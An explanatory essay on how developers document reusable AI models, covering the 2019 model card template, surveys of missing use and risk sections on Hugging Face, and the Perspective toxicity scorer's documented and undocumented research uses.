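# Foreseeing the uses and misuses of a reusable AI model when documenting it

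## What model documentation asks its writers to foresee

A reusable model is a trained AI model that its developer, the person or organisation that made it, releases or sells for others to apply or build on. Examples include an image classifier that a farm-software firm puts into a weed-spotting app and a language model that a hobbyist retrains to write limericks. The developer usually writes the documentation, but downstream users, who apply the model, adapt it or build it into a product, determine what it does in practice, often much later and without telling the developer. So before most of the model's uses exist, the writer has to state what it is for, what it is unfit for, how someone might abuse it and where its accuracy drops.

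How much a developer can learn about a model's uses after release depends on how the model is released. A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can observe uses and stop them. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them independently. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to detect or remedy what happens downstream.

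Several other developers may stand between the original one and the person who finally applies the model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. One family begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and includes 146 derived models over five generations. Some are fine-tuned versions, which someone trained further on new data, and others are compressed copies. IBM's staff could describe the model they had built, but could hardly describe those derived from it several generations later. The documentation of derived models also doesn't reliably repeat the original description. On average, a parent model's documentation is about twice as long as its child's, though the study measured length, not content, so this does not prove that warnings are being lost. Hugging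 Face had grown to 2.96 million models by August 2026, according to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026). Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face figures that put the number of models derived from the Chinese Qwen family alone at 151,448.

### The 2019 template

The usual document for a reusable model is the model card, a short structured account of the model's purpose, test results, limits and risks. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) because systematic errors kept coming to light only after release, when the people affected complained. They cite Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. They argued that a card of one or two pages would let people judge whether a model suited a purpose before deploying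 it.

The model card template has nine sections. *Model details* covers who made the model, when, in which version and under what licence. *Intended use* describes the model's purposes, and *factors* covers the conditions that may change its performance. *Metrics* explains the choice of measures, *evaluation data* and *training data* describe the datasets, and *quantitative analyses* gives results for each group and for combinations of groups, such as older men. The last two sections are *ethical considerations* and *caveats and recommendations*.

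Most of the foresight falls under intended use, factors and ethical considerations, where Mitchell and colleagues give the writer these prompts:

| Prompt | What the writer should answer |
|---|---|
| Primary intended uses | Did the developers have a general or a specific task in mind? Plant recognition worldwide, for instance, or only in the Pacific Northwest? The answer may be as broad or as narrow as they like. |
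| Primary intended users | Did they build the model for entertainment, for hobbyists or for businesses? |
| Out-of-scope uses | What other technology might people confuse the model with, and in which related contexts might they try it? Is there a better model for that need? A sample entry: "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". |
| Relevant factors | Which foreseeable factors (groups of people, recording instruments, surroundings) may change performance, and how did the writer determine them? |
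| Evaluation factors | Which factors does the card report, and why those? If they differ from the relevant factors, why? |
| Human life | Did the developers intend the model to inform decisions about matters such as health or safety? Could someone use it that way? |
| Risks and harms | Who might suffer harm, how likely is it and how severe? If the writer cannot tell, the card should record that the developers considered the matter and that the answer remains unknown. |
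| Fraught uses | "Are there any known model use cases that are especially fraught?" |

The prompts in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" make clear what a writer should record but give much less help with finding it. The question about fraught uses covers only known ones. The paper mentions review by an external board or testing with a particular community as things to record if they happened, not as steps in filling in the card.

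Hugging Face still refers its users to the 2019 paper, and its own *Annotated Model Card Template* takes a similar approach. The template divides uses into direct use, downstream use (an optional field) and out-of-scope use. It also assigns the work to a developer, a project organiser and a "sociotechnic", someone skilled in analysing how technology and society interact over the long term, such as a lawyer, ethicist or sociologist. The project organiser is necessary for the section on uses, and the sociotechnic for the entries on bias and risks. One person may hold all three roles, so a programmer working alone can end up writing the entries on bias and risks.

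### The smile detector's card

Mitchell and colleagues filled in two example cards, one for a model that scores the toxicity of comments and one for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The smile detector is the simpler model, a classifier with two possible answers, and its card is short enough to go through line by line.

Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto developed the model in 2018. It is a convolutional neural network, a standard design for image analysis. They built it by reusing a network trained for face recognition, which they trained further to separate smiling from unsmiling faces.

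Under intended use, the writers list giving details to people who are blind, finding the smiling photos in a collection, and "fun applications" such as drawing cartoon smiles on real pictures. They had younger audiences particularly in mind. The only use they exclude is emotion detection. They say the model is "not suitable for emotion detection" because the people who labelled the training pictures marked how a face looked, not the feeling behind it. A model trained on those labels can learn what a smile looks like, but not whether the person is happy.

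Psychologists have since given more support to that distinction between detecting a smile and inferring an emotion. A group of experts concluded in a review that "it is not possible to confidently infer happiness from a smile", according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) filmed 163 Dutch speakers recounting moments when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. Smiling was a distinguishing feature of only eight, including elation and positive surprise. For nine others, the characteristic expression did not significantly involve a smile (interest went with a turn of the head), and five had no specific facial movement. The participants were young adults from a single language community, so the exact counts may not hold elsewhere. European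 lawmakers drew much the same distinction in the AI Act, which does not treat detecting a smile as emotion recognition unless someone uses it to infer an emotion, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains.

In the factors section, the writers foresaw more factors than they could test. They name gender, age, race and Fitzpatrick skin type (a dermatologists' scale of skin colour) as potentially relevant, along with camera, lens, lighting and humidity. They could test only gender and age, because their pictures came from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs that has no labels for the rest. Race was probably a serious omission, since *InclusiveFaceNet*, an earlier study of face attributes, estimates that one racial subgroup makes up the majority of CelebA. The age label has only two values, young and old, so the card gives no separate result for children,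 although the developers particularly intended the model for younger audiences.

The card reports four error rates, all between 4% and 14% at the chosen threshold. The false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that the model misses, and its complement is recall, the share of true cases that a model flags. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the model marks as smiling. The false discovery rate is the share of "smiling" verdicts that are wrong, and its complement is precision, the share that are right. The false omission rate is the share of "not smiling" verdicts that are wrong. The rates vary by group. "Smiling" verdicts are wrong far more often for older men than for other groups, and the model misses a larger share of men's smiles than of women's.

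The reliability of those figures depends on the labels used to calculate them. For details of the labelling, the card's writers refer readers to the paper that introduced CelebA. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) reports that the CelebA paper attributes the labels to "a professional labeling company" and does not describe the method. When Wu and colleagues had two people independently label 1,000 of the pictures, the two disagreed about smiling in 141. Among 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in the collection, 196 had contradictory smile labels. Disagreement on that scale is about as large as the error rates on the card, so some of the model's apparent errors may be uncertainty about what counts as a smile.

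The last two sections are thin for a demonstration. Under ethical considerations, the writers note that the faces belong to public figures and that the model infers no new information about them. They name no possible harms or fraught uses, which leaves two of their own prompts unanswered. Under caveats, they record the missing race and skin-type data, the binary gender label and their wish for a better test set. They say in the body of the paper, but not on the card, that the model may be a poor choice for a diverse audience and works best where finding smiles matters more than ruling them out. A downstream user would probably want this advice most.

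### Four failures of foresight

The smile detector also helps separate four things a writer may fail to foresee, because each needs a different response.

An unlisted use is one that the documentation neither supports nor rules out. In late 2020 a Canon subsidiary installed cameras in a Chinese office that let employees in only if they smiled, according to Newshub's *Canon only allows smiling employees into Chinese office* (2021). In PetaPixel's *Canon Uses AI Cameras That Only Let Smiling Workers Inside Offices* (2021), a worker complains that companies now manipulate their staff's emotions as well as their time. The Google model detects visible smiles, which is all such a door needs, and its card doesn't list this use as either suitable or unsuitable. An employer could still learn from the card that, if the test results held in the office, the door would lock out smiling men more often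 than smiling women.

An out-of-scope use is one that the documentation describes as unsuitable or unintended. The exclusion of emotion detection, for example, would cover a shop that counted smiles at the till to measure customer satisfaction. The writers foresaw that users might confuse smiles with feelings, and warned against it. Had they not done so, the shop's project would have been an unlisted use, and the owner could have taken the lack of a warning for permission. The boundary is not always sharp, since Canon's door moves towards the excluded category once a manager treats the smile as evidence of happiness.

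Misuse is use that is intended to cause harm or that breaks the developer's stated rules. Many companies set out these rules in an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden or restricted uses. For example, a police force might run the smile detector over photographs of a state funeral to punish anyone who smiled, and the model might do this very well. Hugging Face asks writers to list foreseeable misuse but describes it as use "in a way it will not work for". A writer who takes that literally will look for technical failures and miss cases like the funeral. Even if the documentation included a warning, it would not deter the police. Stopping misuse requires enforceable rules or control over access.

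The fourth failure concerns a supported use in an unfamiliar setting. The card lists describing faces to a blind person as an intended use, but it doesn't show how well the model does this in a dim restaurant through a cheap phone camera. This is a question of out-of-domain performance, which is how well a model works on people, data or settings unlike those it was trained and tested on. The card's writers had thought of lighting and cameras but lacked data on them. One remedy is external validation, which means testing a model on data from a place or group that played no part in building it. The smile detector had no such test, since its training and test pictures both came from CelebA. In the same paper, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a similar approach for a model meant for a fairly uniform workplace, with one test set that matches the staff and another that has harder cases, such as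 children, the elderly and people from outside the usual workforce.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" says that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on "the integrity of the creator(s)", and that cards are unlikely to be standardised tightly enough in the near future to prevent misleading accounts, deliberate or not. It therefore recommends outside audits, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) and better channels for user feedback alongside the card. Even an entirely honest writer, though, could have failed to foresee the office-door and funeral cases.

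The format is even harder to use for general-purpose models, because a system that can attempt almost any task with text or images has no short list of uses. The 2019 guidance also centres on older kinds of evaluation, as *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out, and it doesn't specify how to link each tested ability to its benchmark and prompts or provide a dedicated structure for safety tests.

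## Why the sections on uses and risks are left thin

Most developers who publish a model card leave out much of the information on foreseeable uses and risks that the 2019 template calls for. The best evidence comes from Hugging Face, because researchers can download its cards in bulk. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, collected every card on the site as of 1 October 2022. Of the 74,970 models there, the 32,111 with a card accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

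The researchers used keywords to sort the cards' sections by subject. They found a section on training in 74.3% of cards and one on limitations in only 17.4%. The share with a limitations section was falling by about 0.3 percentage points a week, after allowing for the type of model. Of the sections on uses, 58.2% described the task the developer had built the model for, while 8.1% mentioned misapplication, such as malicious or out-of-scope use. Among the 100 most-downloaded models, 39% of cards covered limitations, and 44.6% of completed uses sections mentioned misapplication.

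Developers tend to fill in the sections they already have the answers to. For example, they can list the batch size and the number of passes through the training data because they chose them. Software can fill in other sections. Only 639 model cards covered environmental impact, and in 542 of them an automatic model-building tool had apparently written the text. The sections on uses and risks depend on what other people will do with the model, which neither the developer's notes nor the training software can show.

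### Later counts

Other researchers have since produced figures from 14% to 75%. In *RiskRAG* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues searched the site's cards in July 2024 to gather material for a tool that drafts risk reports. Chae and colleagues surveyed the 500 most-downloaded models on 11 January 2026 and found that 99.6% had some kind of card. There are also two small reviews, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) and *Learning From the Best* (2026), and a large study of machine-readable component lists, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026).

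| Study | Sample | What the researchers looked for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | All 32,111 cards, October 2022 | A section on limitations | 17.4% |
| Rao and colleagues | All 461,181 cards, July 2024 | A section on risks, limitations, bias, ethics, out-of-scope use, misuse, or responsibility and safety | 14% |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 cards of varied types | Out-of-scope uses | About 60% |
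| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models, January 2026 | Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |
| *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* | About 98,000 models | An entry for technical limitations | 16.7% |
| *Learning From the Best* | 18 popular cards | Keywords for intended use, limitations, risk or misuse | 12 of 18 |

The low figures come from the whole site or a large part of it, including many models that hardly anyone downloads, while the high ones come from popular models or small samples. The figures therefore don't show a decline up to 2024 and then a recovery.

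The studies also used different tests. Chae and colleagues looked for safety keywords based on a US government risk framework, and the most common category was information security. A card can contain such words without naming a single use that the model is unfit for. Rao and colleagues accepted more kinds of section than Liang and colleagues and still found a lower share, but they searched fourteen times as many cards. The drop may reflect which models had joined the site in the meantime, or a different search method. The bill-of-materials study recorded no intended use for any of its models, probably because its method missed text that was there.

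Even where a section exists, it may contain little information about the specific model. Of the 64,116 cards with a risk section in 2024, 96% had text identical to that of another card. There were 2,672 distinct versions among more than 460,000 cards. It is reasonable to copy the warning about bias for a compressed version of a language model, which probably has the original's biases. But if someone retrains the model to sort job applications, the copied text won't cover the new purpose. On the popular cards, Chae and colleagues often found general disclaimers, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", with no account of what the developer had tested or how the model had failed.

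### Hard to write, even with prompts

In Hugging Face's *User Studies*, published in 2022, eight people ranked the sections of a model card by how easy they would be to write. They agreed that uses, and limitations and risks, were the hardest. Yet when they read a card, the section on bias, risks and limitations was the second they turned to. Eight people are too few to settle much, and although two were machine-learning engineers, several others, including a lawyer and an executive assistant, had jobs that don't normally involve building models.

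The company responded by offering ready-made text for that section, based on wording that recurred in the cards of frequently downloaded models of the same type. This gives writers a starting point, and it may also explain some of the duplicates that Rao and colleagues found two years later.

Human readers can distinguish a useful warning from a passing mention, which a keyword count can't do. For *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2023), Bhat, Coursey and colleagues read 132 documents and assessed them against 22 yes-or-no questions drawn from the 2019 template. The sample included 50 Hugging Face cards, 24 model cards on the code-sharing site GitHub, 28 documents from companies, and 30 GitHub documents that never mentioned model cards. More than half of the documents described intended uses, but only 32% described when not to use the model. About 35% discussed ethics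 or bias, and fewer than 10% explained how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem. On average, the Hugging Face cards covered about as much as the documents that never mentioned model cards, so calling a document a "model card" seems to have made little difference.

The best entries were specific. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which detects people, bags and faces in images, warns that the model may fail in the dark, on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, and on objects that are more than 20% hidden. An engineer can discover all of these failures by testing. On ethics, another company's card stated only that the developers had left demographic data out of the model.

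Bhat and colleagues concluded that developers treat documentation as an afterthought and need encouragement while they are still building the model. They made DocML, an add-on for JupyterLab, a program many data scientists use to write and run code. DocML displays the model card's headings beside the code, shows an explanation when the cursor passes over a heading, links to good examples and flags empty sections before the writer exports the card.

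They tested it with 16 people, half of whom worked without it. Each person got some code and a model card that was incomplete and wrong in three places. Participants had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and complete the documentation, then another 20 to build a new model from the same data and update the card.

Three of the eight DocML users added something about ethics, and none of the eight people without the tool did. Those without it wrote mostly about how they had evaluated the model, and only one edited the section on intended use. The difference in who mentioned ethics could still be luck, because if exactly three of the 16 were going to mention it anyway, random assignment would put all three in the DocML group one time in ten. Two of the three recorded that the model used race and ethnicity as inputs, which they could see from the data. Only one of the three considered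 how deploying the model would affect particular groups. But the researchers had just told everyone about the model card proposal, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups. The sessions also lasted only about an hour, too short to tell whether people would keep heeding the tool's prompts.

### What gets in the way

One obstacle is the large number of possible uses. Rao and colleagues describe a use by five elements: its domain, its purpose, the capability involved, the deployer (whoever runs the system) and the subject (whoever it affects). For Canon's office door, the domain is the workplace, the purpose is controlling entry, the capability is smile detection, the deployer is the employer and the subjects are the staff.

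The software for generating examples covers 46 domains. Suppose a model has one capability, and each domain has only five possible purposes, five kinds of deployer and five kinds of subject. That gives 46 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 5,750 combinations. Even if nine in ten make no sense, 575 remain, and a writer who spent two minutes on each would need about 19 hours. With six options instead of five, the total rises to 46 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 9,936.

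The fives and sixes are only illustrative, and a writer can group combinations instead of covering each one separately. If a smile detector misses men's smiles more often than women's, one warning covers its use at both an office door and a shop till. Grouping works less well for misuse, because the harm often comes from the purpose rather than a flaw in the model.

Writers also often know little about the settings where people will use their models. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 22 empirical studies of how people produce and use AI documentation. In several of them, practitioners resisted writing about ethical effects because they felt unqualified to speculate about so many potential uses. Some misunderstood how bias could arise in their work and wrongly said it wasn't relevant. Expertise affects what people notice. In one project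 on documenting healthcare data, machine-learning experts prioritized the dataset's contents, while healthcare experts concentrated on the diagnoses and how staff had collected the data. A developer who publishes a general-purpose model may have no contact with any of the professions that adopt it.

Documentation also earns its writers little credit. According to the studies that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed, practitioners often believe it counts for less in evaluations and promotions than work on the product, and organisations seldom give it priority unless a regulator or client demands it. Often, other people benefit from it more than its writers do. Writers who are short of time sometimes reuse text that describes a different system, which is consistent with the duplication on Hugging Face. Participants in *Healthsheet* (2022), a study of documentation for health datasets, made similar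 complaints, and one said that "we don't have good incentives in place right now" to reward people for such work. That participant did spend a lot of time documenting open-source tools, because that was the accepted practice when launching one.

A large audience doesn't seem to give developers the missing incentive. Among the 500 models that Chae and colleagues surveyed, download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the cards covered safety and governance. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google using more safety terms than the developers of Qwen. The weak link with downloads is consistent with the finding that the top 100 cards in 2022 were fuller than average, because that comparison included the site's least popular models.

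If a better card attracted more downloads, developers would have a reason to write one. Liang and colleagues tested whether it does on 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote new cards for them, which took about 40 minutes each and averaged nearly 600 words. The team compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added, using 92 similar models as a control group.

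Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (margin of error about 11% to 48%), while the control group showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the control group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't very convincing, because they uploaded the two batches only a week apart and Thanksgiving fell within the three weeks after both uploads. The holiday would also have affected the control models.

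The experiment provides only weak evidence that cards increase downloads, and none that they lead people to use models more suitably, because download counts don't show how people use a model. The new cards also covered much more than uses and risks, so any benefit might have come from clearer instructions. A developer who heard about the 29% might write a longer card without being any more candid. The experiment does show that someone other than the developer can draft a full card in under an hour, but not that such a card will cover the uses that matter.

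Candour can also carry risks. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021), a study of how researchers report on the human labelling of their training data, points out that researchers who are unusually open about the messiness of their work expose it to rebuttal, so they have little incentive to be the first to do so. Winecoff and Bogen suggest that developers may also fear legal trouble or bad publicity if outsiders read about potential harms, but they offer this as a plausible guess, not a finding.

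The wording of popular cards fits that guess. Disclaimers appeared in 89.2% of the limitations sections that Liang and colleagues found among the top 100 models, against 11.6% overall. Under one such disclaimer, third parties who deploy the model are responsible for reducing the risks. Fear of liability may therefore produce more text, but a broad disclaimer can protect the developer without giving a hospital or a school any information it could act on.

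Finally, some developers think the question doesn't apply to them. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, spent about 22 hours observing a technology organisation that was trying to introduce responsible AI practices (the "RAI" of the title). Its governance team provided templates, training and personal coaching, but one data scientist filled in only the parts of a template that helped with her immediate task and skipped the section on fairness. Another, asked about possible concerns, immediately answered that the project had none. The researchers suspect that developers have learned from news coverage to think of AI harms mainly in terms of race and gender, so a project involving neither seems safe. The study covered a single organisation, and the researchers relied on notes because they could not record meetings.

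### Could writers foresee more if they tried?

Several of these causes concern willingness rather than ability, so a simpler explanation may be that writers could foresee much more but have no reason to make the effort. If so, requiring them to write should help. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) gathered all 1,898 resulting statements. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed a sample of 300. These covered bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, among other subjects, and the analysis considered how specific and how certain the researchers were about the consequences.

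The requirement got researchers to write something, but it could not by itself make them think hard. At the organisation Nahar and colleagues observed, one team filled in its assessment templates after finishing the work, solely to show clients that it had complied.

The same researchers then ran a trial that tests the explanation more directly. They asked 29 practitioners, most of whom were not already advocates of responsible AI, to list ways their own projects might cause harm. Everyone did the first task without help. Before a second task, about a different kind of harm, each person received two short stories, written by a language model, in which their own system harmed someone. One group received plain stories, while the other received more vivid ones, produced by a process the researchers had designed to make them concrete, severe and surprising. In a sample vivid story, a maintenance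 system keeps postponing repairs to a lift because only one employee, who is disabled, uses it, and he is eventually trapped inside for hours.

People who received plain stories averaged 7.5 minutes on the first task and 8.3 on the second. Those who received vivid stories averaged 5.4 minutes on the first and 16.6 on the second. The vivid-story group also added an average of 1.38 new categories of harm in the second task, compared with 0.31 for the other group. The five people in the vivid-story group who had listed no harms in the first task all listed some in the second.

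One of those five worked on code generation, considered responsible AI irrelevant to it, and spent two minutes on the first task. After reading the stories, the participant acknowledged that such a model could work less well on code written by people who don't use English: "Sure, you can overfit to English." A specialist would likely know about that technical weakness already, so the participant had probably lacked a reason to think about it. The five participants already committed to responsible AI performed about the same with either kind of story. This also points to motivation, since new ideas should have helped them too, but five people are too few to be sure.

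However, the trial does not fully separate motivation from knowledge. The process for writing the vivid stories was designed to find people whom developers tend to overlook, so the stories provided ideas as well as a reason to care. The unaided task always came first, so practice may explain some of the improvement within each group, though not the difference between the groups. The researchers also counted categories of harm without checking how likely each harm was.

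Lack of effort therefore probably explains many of the empty sections, but not all the thin ones. Respondents in Hugging Face's survey found uses and risks the hardest sections to write, and practitioners in other studies doubted they knew enough. Even people who read vivid stories and spent nearly 17 minutes on the task listed only 2.3 harms each on average, for projects they had built themselves and whose uses they already knew.

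## The toxicity scorer that became a research instrument

Perspective API is a free service that scores how "toxic" a comment is. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 to help websites manage their comment sections. The paper that proposed model cards used it as one of its two examples. Researchers then used it for other tasks, such as measuring the tone of political debate, cleaning the text that language models learn from and grading what those models write. Jigsaw had expert staff and took documentation seriously, so its card shows what even a willing developer can miss when documenting a model.

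### From harassment to half a billion requests

In *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Rieder and Skop (2021) traced the project through interviews and Jigsaw's documents. The project began with a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. The staff concluded that abuse silences people and that human moderators could not keep up with the volume of comments.

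Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make someone leave a discussion. It paid crowd workers to rate comments, including some from Wikipedia's discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten people rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it. The model learned from these ratings to score new text from 0 to 1, estimating how likely a reader is to find it toxic. The score does not measure severity, so an obvious but mild insult can score higher than a veiled threat.

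Users soon found errors. Fortune (2017) reported a finding by the technology site Engadget that the phrase "I am a gay black woman" scored 87% for toxicity. Words such as "gay" appeared more often in the toxic training comments than in the harmless ones, and the model had learned the association. To correct this, Jigsaw added Wikipedia articles containing such words to the training data as examples of harmless text.

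In 2021 Jigsaw announced that Perspective API was handling 500 million requests a day. It was free, responded in about a tenth of a second and had Google's backing, all of which *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) counts among the reasons researchers adopted it. The service closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool and offers users no direct help in moving to another one.

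### The card and its exclusions

The 2019 card describes a wide range of intended uses and gives two examples: supporting human moderators and giving feedback to comment authors. It excludes fully automated moderation and judgments about specific individuals. Rieder and Skop found the same two exclusions in Jigsaw's later documentation, where Jigsaw explains that the models will always make some mistakes and that adding scores to people's profiles threatens their privacy.

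Jigsaw did not strictly apply its exclusion of automated moderation. In its 2021 announcement, it promoted the example of FACEIT, a gaming platform that used the scores to warn or ban players, who could then appeal to a human moderator. The card does not explain whether moderation still counts as fully automated if a human steps in only after a ban, so it would have been little help to another platform deciding whether to copy FACEIT.

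The test results on the card show how well the model separated toxic sentences from harmless ones for different groups. Jigsaw's test sentences came from templates, with words for each group swapped in. Version 1 did badly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and version 5 did much better. The card's writers caution that the test covers only "a small set of very specific comments". They give no results for real comments or other kinds of text.

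They also used the difference between the two versions to argue that developers should update a card with every release. The paper calls version 5 the latest, but according to Rieder and Skop, Jigsaw had launched version 6 in August 2018, before the paper came out.

The gap later widened. In 2021 Rieder and Skop found a public card only for the English toxicity model, although Jigsaw also offered scores for threats, insults and other attributes, and covered seven more languages. The 2019 card describes a convolutional neural network, but by 2022 Jigsaw had moved to a single multilingual model with a different design, which it presented in *A New Generation of Perspective API*.

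Jigsaw published further model cards and advice on choosing thresholds, but Hartmann and colleagues report that the published documentation omitted the basic fact that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or about 85 words of English. They also cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. A Hindi-language site could not have learned of this difference from a card for the English model.

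### What 241 papers did with it

To find out how researchers had used the service, Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases of academic papers and found 768 records. They removed duplicates and irrelevant items, obtained the full text of 397 papers and kept 229. They found another 12 by following citations from datasets.

| Use | What the researchers did | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Tested Perspective against labelled comments, often beside other detectors | 83 |
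| Evaluating language models | Scored text that language models had written, or prompts meant to provoke them | 61 |
| Measuring online discourse | Scored posts and comments to study how people talk online | 50 |
| Filtering training data | Removed text with high scores before training a language model | 29 |
| Critique | Examined Perspective itself | 18 |

In 140 of these papers, researchers relied on Perspective as a measuring instrument. The 2019 model card lists none of the three ways they did so, though a reader could have taken "a wide range of use cases" as permission.

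The total of 241 papers is more reliable than the breakdown by type of use. One researcher assigned every paper to a category, mostly from short extracts around each mention of Perspective. A language model's labels, based on the same extracts, matched the researcher's 97.2% of the time on whether to include a paper, but only 80.3% of the time on the type of use. The researcher rechecked the disagreements and changed three labels. The true total is probably higher than 241, since the team could not obtain 57 of the papers it wanted to read, and its database search missed the 12 papers that the team found through citations.

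### One scorer to label, filter and grade

Perspective's use in language-model research grew out of a benchmark called *RealToxicityPrompts*. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 sentences from the web, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, then cut each sentence in half and scored both halves. They gave the first halves to language models as prompts, had each model write 25 continuations for each, and scored those too. With prompts that Perspective rated as harmless, GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, had about a 50% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation.

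One way the same researchers tried to reduce the problem was to train GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, on additional documents with low toxicity scores. For harmless prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23%. They used Perspective to label the prompts, help select the training text and score the results.

AI companies took up both practices. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, filtered text before training a model on it. They tried thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, far below the 0.5 at which Gehman and colleagues called a text toxic. They warned that Jigsaw had aimed its bias corrections at higher scores. In an example from AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google*, "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32%, while the same sentence with "French man" scored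 3%. Both sentences would pass a filter set at 0.5, but one set at 0.2 would remove the Black woman's comment.

Google's *GLaM* (2021) evaluates a new language model for toxicity using RealToxicityPrompts and Perspective. Perspective couldn't process empty text, so the developers gave empty continuations a toxicity score of zero. This is reasonable if silence represents a refusal, but a model that never answered would get a perfect score. HELM, Stanford University's continuing comparison of language models, later included RealToxicityPrompts as well.

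Hartmann and colleagues argue that using one tool for all these jobs hides its mistakes. Suppose a text collection has 1,000 harmless sentences in African-American English and 1,000 in standard English, and the scorer wrongly flags 200 of the former and 50 of the latter. Filtering with the scorer removes the flagged sentences, so the model is trained on less of the dialect. If the model writes in the dialect anyway, the scorer wrongly flags one harmless sentence in five. A developer who then chooses the version with the lowest toxicity score will tend to choose one that avoids the dialect, and the benchmark will show an improvement.

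Those numbers are invented, but Hartmann and colleagues cite studies showing that Perspective flags African-American English too often and that filtering removes a disproportionate amount of this dialect. They acknowledge that their evidence for the whole cycle is qualitative. Nobody has measured how much more bias results from using one scorer repeatedly than from using it once.

### Toxicity is not incivility

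Many political scientists had a different problem, because they wanted to measure something other than toxicity. *Incivility or invalidity?* (Gervais, Dye and Chin, 2025), which Hartmann and colleagues cite, compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgments of political incivility. The best F1 across all possible thresholds was 0.33.

F1 combines precision and recall in a single figure:

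F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. If the two were equal, an F1 of 0.33 would mean that the scorer missed two-thirds of the uncivil tweets and that two-thirds of its flags were wrong. If it caught every uncivil tweet, about 80% of its flags would be wrong. F1 also depends on how common uncivil tweets are. If a fifth of the tweets were uncivil, flagging every tweet would also give 0.33.

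The low figure does not prove that Perspective was bad at detecting toxicity, because human coders may count politely worded statements as uncivil, such as a politician calling an opponent a traitor. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) had already found toxicity models inadequate for a similar task. Hartmann and colleagues name later studies that still used the toxicity score to measure incivility without acknowledging the difference, including one from 2023 that reported rising incivility among American politicians on Twitter.

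The score is also easy to misread. Gehman and colleagues treated it as a probability because Jigsaw had adjusted the scores to work as probabilities. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that half the comments in the dataset Jigsaw used for that adjustment were toxic. Toxic text is much rarer in most real collections.

On the balanced dataset, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a comment is toxic. If only 5% of the comments on a website are toxic, the starting odds are 5 to 95 instead of 1 to 1. The odds for a comment with that score then become 9 × 5/95, or about 0.47 to 1, which is a probability of 32%. A comment that scores 0.5 has only a 5% chance of being toxic, the same as a comment picked at random. This assumes that the website's toxic and harmless comments otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's dataset. A researcher who reports what share of a debate is toxic has to account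 for the different starting odds, but a moderator who uses the scores only to decide which comments to read first can ignore them, since the order stays the same.

### The same text with a different score

Jigsaw also kept retraining the model. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences in February 2023, more than two years after the original scores. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports a 49% fall, but these counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

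Many of the changes look like improvements. The score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The original score was presumably high because of the English meaning of the first word. The score for the start of a question about developing an internet-connected product fell from 0.78 to 0.02, while scores rose sharply for several phrases containing obscenities that the old version had missed. Retraining probably helped moderators, who want the best available judgment on today's comments, but it made the service worse for researchers who needed to compare scores from different years.

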